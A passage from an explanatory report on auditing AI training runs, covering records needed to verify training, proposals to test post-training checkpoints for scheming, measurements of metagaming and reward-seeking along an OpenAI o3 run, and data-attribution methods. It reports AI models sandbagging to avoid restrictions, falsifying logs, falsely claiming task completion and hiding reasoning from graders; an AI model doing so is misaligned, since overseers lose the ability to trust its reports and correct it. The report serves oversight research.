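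Zero-knowledge proofs would let anyone check a training run without rerunning it or seeing the data or the weights. The provider would publish a mathematical proof that it had carried out the training computation correctly on the data it had committed to. Such proofs take a long time to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 protocol that took 22 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 images, for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, the 78,000 steps of Jia and colleagues' runs would take more than three years. For logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, another system needed 72 seconds and a 350-megabyte proof for one pass over about 260,000 examples. On these figures, the technique is far from usable for large language models. A proof would also cover only the computation, so somebody would still have to check that the data matched the provider's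 description.

### The records this audit needs

Researchers have tried reruns on a small language model, GPT-2, both with a tolerance and with a rounding log. To audit pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in this way, the auditor needs the following:

- **The initial weights**, or the seed and code that generate them. If the run started from an existing model, the auditor needs the same records for that model.
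- **The training data themselves, in order and batch by batch**, with any batches that staff skipped. A description of the corpus is no substitute, because the auditor has to train on the data.
- **Held-out examples** that the provider never used for training, as the baseline for the memorisation test.
- **Full training states at regular intervals**, close enough together that an honest rerun stays within the tolerance. For the memorisation test, weights alone are enough.
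- **The training code and the settings at every step**, including the step size and the seeds for any randomness during training.
- **The hardware and software configuration**, and a rounding log if the auditor wants an exact match.
- **Dated hashes of the data and checkpoints**, lodged with an outsider during the run. An auditor can repeat segments without them, but can't rule out that the provider wrote the record afterwards.
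- **The final checkpoint**, which has to match the model on the market. The hash in the Model Documentation Form can confirm this if the provider distributes the weights.

To repeat a reinforcement learning update, an auditor would also need the environments, the scoring code and the rollouts from that step. None of the protocols described here covers this case.

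## An audit that looks for misaligned goals arising during post-training

A model may acquire a goal that nobody intended even if the provider records the training run honestly and an auditor confirms the record by repeating parts of the run. Reinforcement learning is a likely source of such goals, because the scoring code can reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that outsiders look for these goals by examining the post-training run as well as the finished model. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal.

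### When the finished model gives nothing away

The proposal concerns scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. It covers only goals that stay fairly stable across tasks, so a model that lies in one odd test doesn't count as scheming. It focuses mainly on ambitious goals that could lead to people losing control of the model.

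According to Apollo Research, a scheming model escapes detection in the final checkpoint only if it is both competently covert and hard to read. A competently covert model never misbehaves badly when its developers could catch it. A model is hard to read if people don't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Developers can therefore detect a covert model that writes its plans in its chain of thought, or an unreadable model that misbehaves because it wrongly concludes that nobody is watching. Reasoning can become hard to read even if the model doesn't try to hide it.

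Suppose a model has acquired the goal of staying in use. At step 2,000 of reinforcement learning, it fails some test questions on purpose and writes in its chain of thought that a high score would lead the developers to restrict it. By the final checkpoint, at step 10,000, it still fails some of them on purpose, but only where mistakes look natural, and it no longer writes down why. An auditor who tests only the final checkpoint sees a model that is slightly weak in one subject, and would miss the explanation that can be read at step 2,000.

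The case for this audit depends on scheming being substantially easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about this but considers it likely, and thinks the assessments would be justified even if it were only plausible. One reason to expect this is that a newly discovered strategy may require the model to reason step by step. Pressure to give shorter answers can later remove that reasoning while the strategy remains. Each time developers catch and penalise misbehaviour, the model can also learn which kinds they catch.

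The premise would be false if misaligned goals were already covert and unreadable when they first arose, for example because they came from pretraining. It would also fail if researchers learned to read a finished model's goals from its activations, since the final checkpoint would then be enough for the audit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model that only wants high reward on its current task would probably be noticeable at first, but contrasts it with models that pursue related aims, such as being deployed.

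Researchers could test the premise by training models to acquire a known hidden goal and giving a mixture of checkpoints to auditors who don't know which ones have it. If the auditors found the goal no more often in the intermediate checkpoints than in the final ones, the premise would be wrong for models of that kind. The result might not carry over to models that become schemers on their own, which Apollo Research says nobody has yet seen.

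OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides better evidence that tests of a finished model miss failures. It reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access. But these failures appeared in use, so they aren't evidence that testing an earlier checkpoint would have caught them.

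### Reasoning about tests along one OpenAI run

More direct evidence on the premise comes from part of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) ran checkpoints from this part through alignment tests from an earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which check, for instance, whether a model falsifies records under pressure. The share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between the early and late checkpoints, although the run contained no alignment environments.

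The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not just started to mention alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming, a broader category, rose on both kinds of test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story the model has been given. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

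These figures count what the model wrote, and another model did most of the classifying. People noticed only after extensive reading that late checkpoints also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading them. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. Being aware of tests is also different from having a hidden goal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious persona, and its rate of successful cheating in the training environments stayed very low.

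The comparison between the late checkpoint and the released o3 is more useful for judging Apollo Research's premise:

| Test | Answers with metagaming, late checkpoint → released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | No figure given |
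| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The first row shows what the premise predicts. Someone who tested only the released model would have little reason to suspect that its predecessor falsified logs in almost every attempt and often reasoned about who might check. The later model may have become honest, or it may have learned to behave well in such tests without writing down why, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. The last row shows the opposite, because deliberate underperformance was easier to see in the released model than in the checkpoint. On this evidence, earlier checkpoints sometimes reveal more than the released model and sometimes less, which is a reason to test both.

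### Measuring what the model doesn't write down

Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions its beliefs about the grader misses cases where the model acts on those beliefs without mentioning them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed those beliefs and observed whether behaviour changed too. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it does what it believes the grader rewards. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because capable models may recognise the test.

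Instead, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a coding style *f* and another authority, such as users, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The measure is

gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, users want *f*),

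where *R* is how often the copy writes code in style *f*. If the copies do so 80 and 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The conflict between authorities is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), because a rate that is already close to 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further.

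They tested four checkpoints from the o3 run with three coding styles and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, 144 in all, to cover six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew along the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

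The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87 per cent of attempts after fine-tuning on documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion, and in 9 per cent after fine-tuning on documents that described it as rewarding honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In log-odds, the gap between the two sets of documents grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. A test on falsifying logs gave a similar pattern. As a side effect, fine-tuning on either set of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because all the documents mentioned honesty.

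To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement usually identified the authority each version was trained to please, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. In another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

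This is good evidence that the o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to what they believed the grader rewarded, but much weaker evidence of scheming. A model that wants reward for its own sake and a model that seeks reward to protect some other goal could produce the same gap, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that doesn't distinguish between them. An auditor would need other methods to find out why the model was seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call for audits of checkpoints during training, as well as checks after deployment, in their summary for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

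### Testing checkpoints

Apollo Research divides training-run assessments into checkpoint evaluations, data inspections and process reviews. In a checkpoint evaluation, the auditor tests intermediate versions of the model for tendencies such as seeking power or gaming its own training, without seeing the training data. Either the auditor sends a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or the developer lets the auditor query the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because the auditor can follow up on a strange answer. A measurement like Højmark and colleagues' also requires fine-tuning copies of each checkpoint, so the auditor needs either the weights or a developer willing to do the fine-tuning.

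The more briefly a tendency is visible, the more checkpoints the developer has to keep. If telltale reasoning appears for only 200 steps in a run of 10,000, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps has a 20 per cent chance of capturing it, while saving one every 200 steps is certain to. Saving every 200 steps produces 50 checkpoints. For a model with 100 billion weights, these would take up 10 terabytes without the optimiser's averages, which these tests don't need.

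The auditor also has to read possibly a great many of the model's raw chains of thought, which competitors could use to train their own models. Apollo Research describes such information as diffuse, because it is valuable mainly in bulk. A developer can protect it by having the auditor work on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave them. Concentrated information, such as an improvement to the training algorithm, fits into a few sentences. An auditor who has read it can't forget it, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

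### Inspecting the data between two checkpoints

A checkpoint evaluation can show that a model pretends to comply in a test, but not that it did so in training and earned reward for it. The auditor needs a data inspection to show that. Apollo Research lists the materials in order of sensitivity: the fine-tuning datasets, then the reinforcement learning environments and reward models, then the rollouts. The auditor also has to know details such as the training objective, the batch size and what the developer does with failed attempts to interpret the rollouts, so this inspection exposes the most concentrated information.

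Knowing where a tendency came from can also help the developer fix it. If one bad dataset taught the model to game its training, the developer can remove that dataset, but the fix is much harder if hundreds of environments each encouraged the behavior slightly. Apollo Research worries that developers' own teams will be under pressure to conclude that the cause was local and easy to repair.

Apollo Research suggests starting with a small pilot. The developer and auditor find two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently. For instance, a model might reason about its grader in 3 per cent of answers at step 6,000 and in 15 per cent at step 6,100. The developer then shares only the training data from those 100 steps, which is 1 per cent of a 10,000-step run. The auditor can look for a new environment, a change in the scoring code or a group of rollouts that earned high reward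 for the suspicious reasoning.

This design protects the developer well, but it favours sudden changes, which probably have local causes more often than gradual changes do. The grader gap in the o3 run rose across several checkpoints, and if the pressure was spread over the whole run, a narrow slice of it might contain nothing unusual. A pilot that found a faulty dataset would therefore be weak evidence that other misbehaviour has equally simple causes.

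The developer could limit what it gives away in two other ways. It could share data from an old run whose secrets have lost much of their value. Or it could run the auditor's grading instructions on the data in-house and return only the scores, perhaps with the highest-scoring examples. The auditor would still need some raw data to check whether the instructions worked on that particular model.

### Reviewing the developer's decisions

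In a process review, the developer documents what its staff saw during the run and how they responded. They may have fixed a flaw in a scoring program and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, or added examples of better behaviour. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a larger response, in which OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards.

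Each response may be sensible, but a series of them can select for a model that merely looks well behaved. Suppose a checkpoint's reasoning reveals a bad goal. Each attempted repair has a 30 per cent chance of removing the goal, a 10 per cent chance of only hiding it and a 60 per cent chance of leaving it visible. After one repair, the chance of a hidden goal is 10 per cent. If the developer keeps trying until the reasoning looks clean, the chance rises to

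10 / (30 + 10) = 25 per cent.

An auditor who sees only the final model doesn't know that there was ever a goal to hide, but a log of the repairs made during post-training would show that there was.

Apollo Research expects developers to accept process reviews more readily than data inspections, because they could share a redacted log. The log would be hard to judge, since nobody yet knows how many repairs of this kind are too many. An auditor would also want to check the log against saved checkpoints and the original messages.

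### What developers find in their own runs

Developers already do some of this themselves. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic describes part of its work as "training monitoring". According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training.

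Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI discovered that some graders had mistakenly been able to read the models' chains of thought. A grader that gives lower scores for alarming reasoning teaches the model to leave that reasoning out of its chain of thought. OpenAI found the mistake by building an automatic detector and applying it to previous runs, which it could do only because it still had suitable records of them. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, affecting 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

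OpenAI concluded that the effect on its models was probably small, and Redwood Research mostly agreed. But Redwood's review shows that outsiders can verify little of this. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1 per cent of those, the grader could have penalised only 15 attempts in every million. In a very large run, even that might be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals. To assess this, a reader would need to know how much reinforcement learning took place, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research judged that the published evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

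### How much assurance an outside audit could give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) for audits of leading AI companies. The levels cover safety and security in general, but the last column below applies them to post-training. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Estimated cost | What it could support about a post-training run |
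|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's information, over weeks or a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Test results for checkpoints the company supplied |
| AAL-2 | Mainly direct evidence, gathered over months | $1 million or more | Findings from checkpoints, data and decisions the auditor sampled |
| AAL-3 | Full access and continuous monitoring, over years | Several million dollars a year | Claims about the whole run, including its branches |
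| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, with safeguards against determined cheating | Several million dollars a year | The same claims, even if the company tried to hide a run |

Apollo Research wants auditors to be able to confirm, for example, that no checkpoint in a run was gaming its training for the sake of a hidden goal. That claim covers every checkpoint and branch, but auditors at AAL-2 assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They could therefore report only that they found nothing in the checkpoints they tested. Confirming the full claim would take something like AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues consider at least very difficult today. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

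The higher levels require far more than query access to the model. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, information about training, records of how the company used its computing power, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff. They also want secure environments in which the company can't observe the auditor's tests. This requirement conflicts with the easiest version of Apollo Research's proposal, in which the developer runs the tests itself and could train later models to pass them.

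### Secrecy, method and expertise

Companies may reasonably refuse to show outsiders how they train their best models. Apollo Research replies that financial auditors, chip manufacturers and security firms already handle their clients' most valuable secrets. This is a fair answer for data that can stay on the developer's machines, but a weaker one for an algorithm that an auditor could remember and take to the next client. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines an alternative, an internal audit department that reports to the board. Such a department would expose fewer secrets, but outsiders would have more reason to doubt its independence.

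A more serious objection is that there is no proven method. Auditors can't develop one without access to real runs, and developers have little reason to give access to auditors without a method. Apollo Research proposes building up access and methods together gradually, starting with tests that developers run on their own checkpoints. That seems sensible for research, but until auditors have shown they can find hidden goals planted in test models, a clean result will be weak evidence that a real model has no hidden goals.

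Developers also know their training runs much better than any outsider. Apollo Research concedes this for problems that hurt the product, such as cheating that slows down learning, so it doubts that outside assessments would save developers much money. But it argues that a well-hidden goal may do no visible harm to the product, which gives a busy team little incentive to search for it. Even a team that searched carefully would have to disclose confidential material to prove to outsiders that it had. If more than one developer took part, an outside group could also pool what it learned about scheming from each.

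Delay is less of a problem for this audit than for tests of the finished model, because auditors can work while training continues. Regulation could make the assessments compulsory, but Apollo Research doesn't expect this to happen in time and relies on developers to cooperate.

### The records this audit needs

- **Checkpoints from the whole of post-training**, including abandoned branches, with the weights or a way to fine-tune copies. The model from just before post-training serves as a baseline.
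- **Raw chains of thought** from tests of those checkpoints, before anyone summarises or edits them.
- **The fine-tuning datasets**, with the stage at which the developer used each one and the names of any earlier models that generated the examples.
- **The environments, scoring code and reward models**, in the version in use at each step.
- **The rollouts with their rewards and step numbers**, including attempts that the developer filtered out, or at least all rollouts between selected pairs of checkpoints.
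- **The reinforcement learning settings**, such as the objective and batch size, without which the rollouts are hard to interpret.
- **A record of what each grader could read**, especially whether it saw the chain of thought.
- **The results of the developer's own tests and monitors during the run**, with the test questions and the checkpoint each result belongs to.
- **A dated log of decisions**, stating what staff observed, what they changed and which checkpoint they continued from.

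## An audit that traces a behaviour to the data that produced it

Once an auditor knows that a model began to misbehave between two checkpoints, they must find the training data that caused the misbehaviour. Companies seldom publish the records needed for this, so researchers have developed the methods on a few models whose makers released nearly everything.

### Pythia's checkpoints and data order

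Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a set of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and the same eight on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each group of eight, every model saw the same data in the same order.

For each model they published 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every thousandth step after that. They also published a script that reproduces the contents of every batch. With both, anyone can list what the model had read by a given checkpoint.

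One of their own studies depended on this. For each checkpoint, they counted how often the numbers in an arithmetic problem, or the names in a trivia question, had appeared in the data so far, and compared the counts with the model's accuracy. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, higher counts went with higher accuracy only after about step 65,000, roughly 45 per cent of the way through training. The finished models alone could show the link between frequency and accuracy, but not when it arose.

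### Replaying the end of a run with different data

A correlation like this doesn't prove that the data caused the behaviour. Biderman and colleagues tested for a cause directly by loading the weights and optimiser state from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then training to the end again. The text and its order were the same, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. They repeated the last 7 per cent of training this way for four model sizes, and also the last 21 per cent for the model with 1.4 billion weights.

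Biderman and colleagues then ran two tests of gender bias. The first, WinoBias, checks which pronoun a model connects with an occupation. Every replayed model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than the original, and the largest, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. The second test, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. Bias fell on this test too, but the scores fluctuated during training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the test caused this. The models' general ability to predict text changed little.

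This design is strong because only the pronouns differ. Two separate training corpora would also have differed in subjects, style and sources.

But the experiment shows only that late data can reduce a bias, not that late data produced it. The original bias may have come from the first 93 per cent of training, and the altered pronouns may only have counteracted it. To find the origin, an auditor would also have to replay earlier parts of the run, which would take more compute.

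### More seeds and fuller records

A single training run can't show whether the same data would have produced the same behaviour in another run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) therefore trained five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million weights, nine more times each. They published about 7,000 new checkpoints and the shuffled data for every seed.

The runs mostly developed alike and reached similar accuracy, except for two runs with 410 million weights, which were clear outliers and whose loss jumped suddenly during training. Individual answers varied more between runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, models of the same size with different seeds scored only about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. An auditor who traces one odd answer to its data may therefore be explaining a difference that came from the seed.

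van der Wal and colleagues changed the starting weights and the batches together, so their results don't show how much of the variation comes from data order alone. For a replay like the pronoun experiment, a better control is a second replay from the same checkpoint with the data unchanged.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released records of larger models. *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools that show which data the model saw at each step. For the next generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announces thousands of checkpoints, the full training data, the code and the logs, for models with up to 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extends the release to the "model flow", its term for every stage, checkpoint and data point behind the models. The release covers pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens,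 two shorter stages after that, and post-training.

These records also show that a training run can split into parallel branches. In the middle stage of training the 32-billion-weight model, Ettinger and colleagues trained two copies on 100 billion tokens each and merged them. An auditor tracing a behaviour through that stage needs the data and checkpoints for both copies.

### Adding up the influence of one example

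A replay tests one suspicion at a time, so the auditor first needs a way to choose which of millions of examples to suspect. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, a method for ranking them.

Let *z* be a training example and *z*′ a test example whose answer the auditor wants to explain. Each time training uses *z*, the loss on *z*′ may fall or rise. The influence of *z* on *z*′ is the sum of these falls, with rises counted as negative. If every step uses a single example, the influences of all training examples add up exactly to the net fall in the loss on *z*′ over the run.

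Measuring this directly would mean choosing *z*′ before training and computing its loss at every step. For small steps, however, the fall is close to the step size times the dot product of two gradients. (A dot product multiplies the gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive if both examples pull the weights in broadly the same direction.) TracIn's practical version calculates this product only at saved checkpoints:

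influence of *z* on *z*′ ≈ Σᵢ *η*ᵢ ∇ℓ(*w*ᵢ, *z*) · ∇ℓ(*w*ᵢ, *z*′),

where *w*ᵢ stands for the weights at checkpoint *i*, *η*ᵢ for the step size in the stretch before it, and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss.

The toy model with one weight (loss ½(*w* − *y*)², gradient *w* − *y*) shows why a single checkpoint can be misleading. The step size is now 0.1, and the right answer is 10 for training example A and 4 for test example T. Training starts from *w* = 0. A step on A moves the weight to 1, and the software saves a checkpoint. Other examples then move the weight to 5. A second step on A moves it to 5.5, and the software saves the final checkpoint.

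| Checkpoint | Gradient on A | Gradient on T | Step size × product | Actual fall in T's loss during the step on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | −9 | −3 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| *w* = 5.5 (final) | −4.5 | 1.5 | −0.675 | −0.625 |
| Sum | | | 2.025 | 2.875 |

Over the run, A reduced the loss on T by 2.875. The estimate from both checkpoints is too low, but it has the right sign. An auditor with only the final checkpoint would get −0.675 and conclude that A had made the model worse on T. By that checkpoint the weight had passed 4, so A was pulling it away from the right answer. But A had most of its effect in the first step, when it pulled the weight towards 4.

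The sum can also be wrong. Suppose the model had trained on A only in the second step, and some other example had moved the weight from 0 to 1. The checkpoints and the TracIn score of 2.025 would be the same, but the true influence of A would be −0.625. The formula assumes that training uses each example once between consecutive checkpoints. This may hold when a small dataset is repeated many times, but it fails when a language model sees a document only once in the whole run. The auditor then needs the data order to know which checkpoint to use for each document. Garima and colleagues see some merit in ignoring the order, because it would differ in another run. That makes sense for judging an example's general worth, but an auditor needs to know what happened in this run.

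### How well the estimates hold up

Garima and colleagues used a small network that reads handwritten digits to compare scores from a few checkpoints with scores computed at every training step. A checkpoint from the middle of training matched the every-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. Late gradients are often tiny because the model has stopped learning, so they carry little information about how it learned.

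They also deliberately mislabelled 10 per cent of the images in another training set. When they ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss, the top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two rival methods. The errors found varied by checkpoint. An early one revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one revealed more mislabelled trucks.

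An example's influence can change sign during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a small network that learned the features of plants and animals. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" improved its performance on "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made its performance on "sparrow" worse. Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern by retraining without the example. They also removed examples for short periods, which did the most damage when the measured influence was at its peak. In language models, they found similarly abrupt changes in the influence of some tokens, such as delimiters.

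The exact version of TracIn assumes one example per step and plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls unrealistic. For real batches, the method splits the estimated effect among the examples in proportion to their dot products, and the formula has to change for an optimiser such as Adam. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. A high score is therefore a reason to retrain without the example and see whether the behaviour goes away.

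### How closely checkpoints can date a behaviour

A Pythia batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so about a million sequences, or 2.1 billion tokens, lie between checkpoints that are 1,000 steps apart. If a behaviour is absent at step 65,000 and present at step 66,000, an auditor can use the data order to identify the million or so sequences the model was trained on in between, but can't narrow them down further from the checkpoints.

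With a full training state from step 65,000, the auditor can rerun that stretch of training and save the weights every ten steps. This takes about 0.7 per cent of the compute for the whole run. If the behaviour appears again at the same point, the candidates narrow to roughly 10,000 sequences, which is few enough for an automatic search and some human reading.

The test also limits how precisely an audit can date a behaviour. If a model shows a behaviour in 5 per cent of its answers, a test with 100 prompts will find between one and nine cases about 97 per cent of the time. Finding three cases at one checkpoint and seven at the next is therefore weak evidence that anything changed. Using more prompts reduces this uncertainty, but a behaviour that grows slowly over 50,000 steps still has no clear starting point.

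Even an exact date leaves the cause open, because the last examples before a behaviour appears may only complete what much earlier data began.

### A fault traced to its source in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) followed an unwanted behaviour from discovery to retraining. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one taken after supervised fine-tuning and one after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The later checkpoint sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, while the earlier one almost never did. According to Xiao and Aranguri, standard safety tests miss this because their harmful requests don't include such instructions.

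To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri took prompts on which the two checkpoints answered differently. They fed both answers to the earlier checkpoint and subtracted one set of average activations from the other, which gave a direction for the change in behaviour. They did the same with the better and worse answers in each preference pair. A pair is suspect if its direction is similar to that of the behaviour, since training on it pushes the model the same way. They hadn't known about the fault and found it by grouping prompts and training pairs by similarity.

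In the suspect pairs, the AI model that graded the answers had marked one that complied with a harmful request as better than one that refused. Xiao and Aranguri then retrained from the earlier checkpoint. Removing 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by about 63 per cent, and swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78 per cent, to 1.7 per cent of answers.

This is strong evidence that the pairs contributed to the fault, although some of the fault remained. Xiao and Aranguri used surprisingly few records: one checkpoint from before the stage, one from after it, the data and the training code. They did not use the data order, so they could identify the stage and the examples responsible but not the step at which the fault appeared. Ranking all the pairs took about 12 hours on one H100 and cost around $30, excluding any retraining. They chose OLMo because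 they knew of no other recent, competitive open model with the necessary records.

A description of the dataset would have been a poor substitute for the audit, because a topic's share of the data seems to be an unreliable guide to its effect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares the topics in OLMo's post-training data with the directions in which the model's weights changed. Political content made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the sampled data but corresponded to none of the directions the method found. Mathematics made up 5 to 8 per cent of the data but only 1.5 per cent of the directions. The method may have missed some changes.

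### What the finished model still reveals

Auditors often have only the finished model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, suggest asking how sensitive that model is to each example. Their standard is to train the model a little further on the example and measure what changes. Simple gradient calculations sometimes approximate the result well, but less so as the further training gets longer. Influence functions, which also account for the curvature of the loss, are more stable, but less accurate than Wei and colleagues expected. In the toy model, −0.675 is a sensitivity of this kind, and a reasonable estimate of what more training on A would do to T.

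Finished models retain some traces of their training history. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights on six sets of facts about people under invented names, one set after another. When they averaged the model's activations for each set, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 per cent accuracy, including names that weren't in the classifier's training data.

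The method recovers the order of six stages, but only because the researchers already knew which names belonged together and had stage labels they could use to find the line. In a simpler experiment with two stages, accuracy on individual training questions was only about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Repeating an old dataset also moved it to the recent end of the line, and training on a dataset for longer moved it in the same direction, so an auditor could mistake a heavily used dataset for a late one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the method could reveal anything about the order of pretraining data.

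*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a model matches a logged order of training examples. Its purpose is to let a developer prove that somebody else's model derives from its own. Because memorisation of a text fades as training continues, the test measures the rank correlation between the probability a model gives each training example and the example's logged training step.

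The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can detect it with enough examples. With a correlation *r* and *n* examples, the test statistic is approximately *r*√*n*. For *r* = 0.01, 10,000 examples give a statistic of 1, which could easily be chance, but a million give 10, which is very unlikely to be. The test linked more than 40 fine-tuned models to the Pythia or OLMo model they came from, with a p-value of at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. A correlation of 0.01 is still too weak to locate a single document in the training order, so the test can't reconstruct an order that nobody recorded.

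This seems to contradict Biderman and colleagues, who found that training order had little effect on what Pythia models memorised. But they counted only passages that a model could continue word for word for 32 tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for slight shifts in probability across a very large sample, which can reveal an effect too small to show up in that count.

The order test also found a probable mistake in Pythia's records. A widely used model with 2.8 billion weights is documented as trained on the deduplicated data, but it matches the order of the original data, and the probability of such a match by chance is about 10⁻⁶⁰. If the records are wrong, anyone who attributed that model's behaviour to the documented data was searching the wrong text. The test could detect the mismatch because both data orders were public.

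An auditor could use the same test on a provider's log, but would have to guard against forgery. The test assumes the provider shuffled the data at random before training, but a provider could invent a matching log afterwards by sorting its documents by the probabilities the finished model gives them. Fixing the random seed before the run, as in the audit of the claimed training run, would prevent this. A provider that doesn't want to reveal its whole corpus could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

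### The records this audit needs

The essential records are:

- **The training data for the stage under suspicion**, as individual examples that the auditor can search, remove or alter.
- **A checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and one from after**, including those of any parallel copies that the developer later merged.
- **The training code and settings**, so that the auditor can retrain with changed data.
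- **The data order and a full training state**, if the auditor wants to date a behaviour within a stage or replay part of one. To retrain a whole stage from its starting checkpoint, as Xiao and Aranguri did, neither is necessary.

Other records make the audit cheaper or its result firmer:

- **Closely spaced checkpoints**, especially from periods when the loss was falling quickly. They reduce the number of suspects and the amount of training to repeat.
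- **Runs with other seeds**, even of smaller models, which show whether a behaviour depends on chance.
- **Test results from along the run**, which tell the auditor where to start looking.
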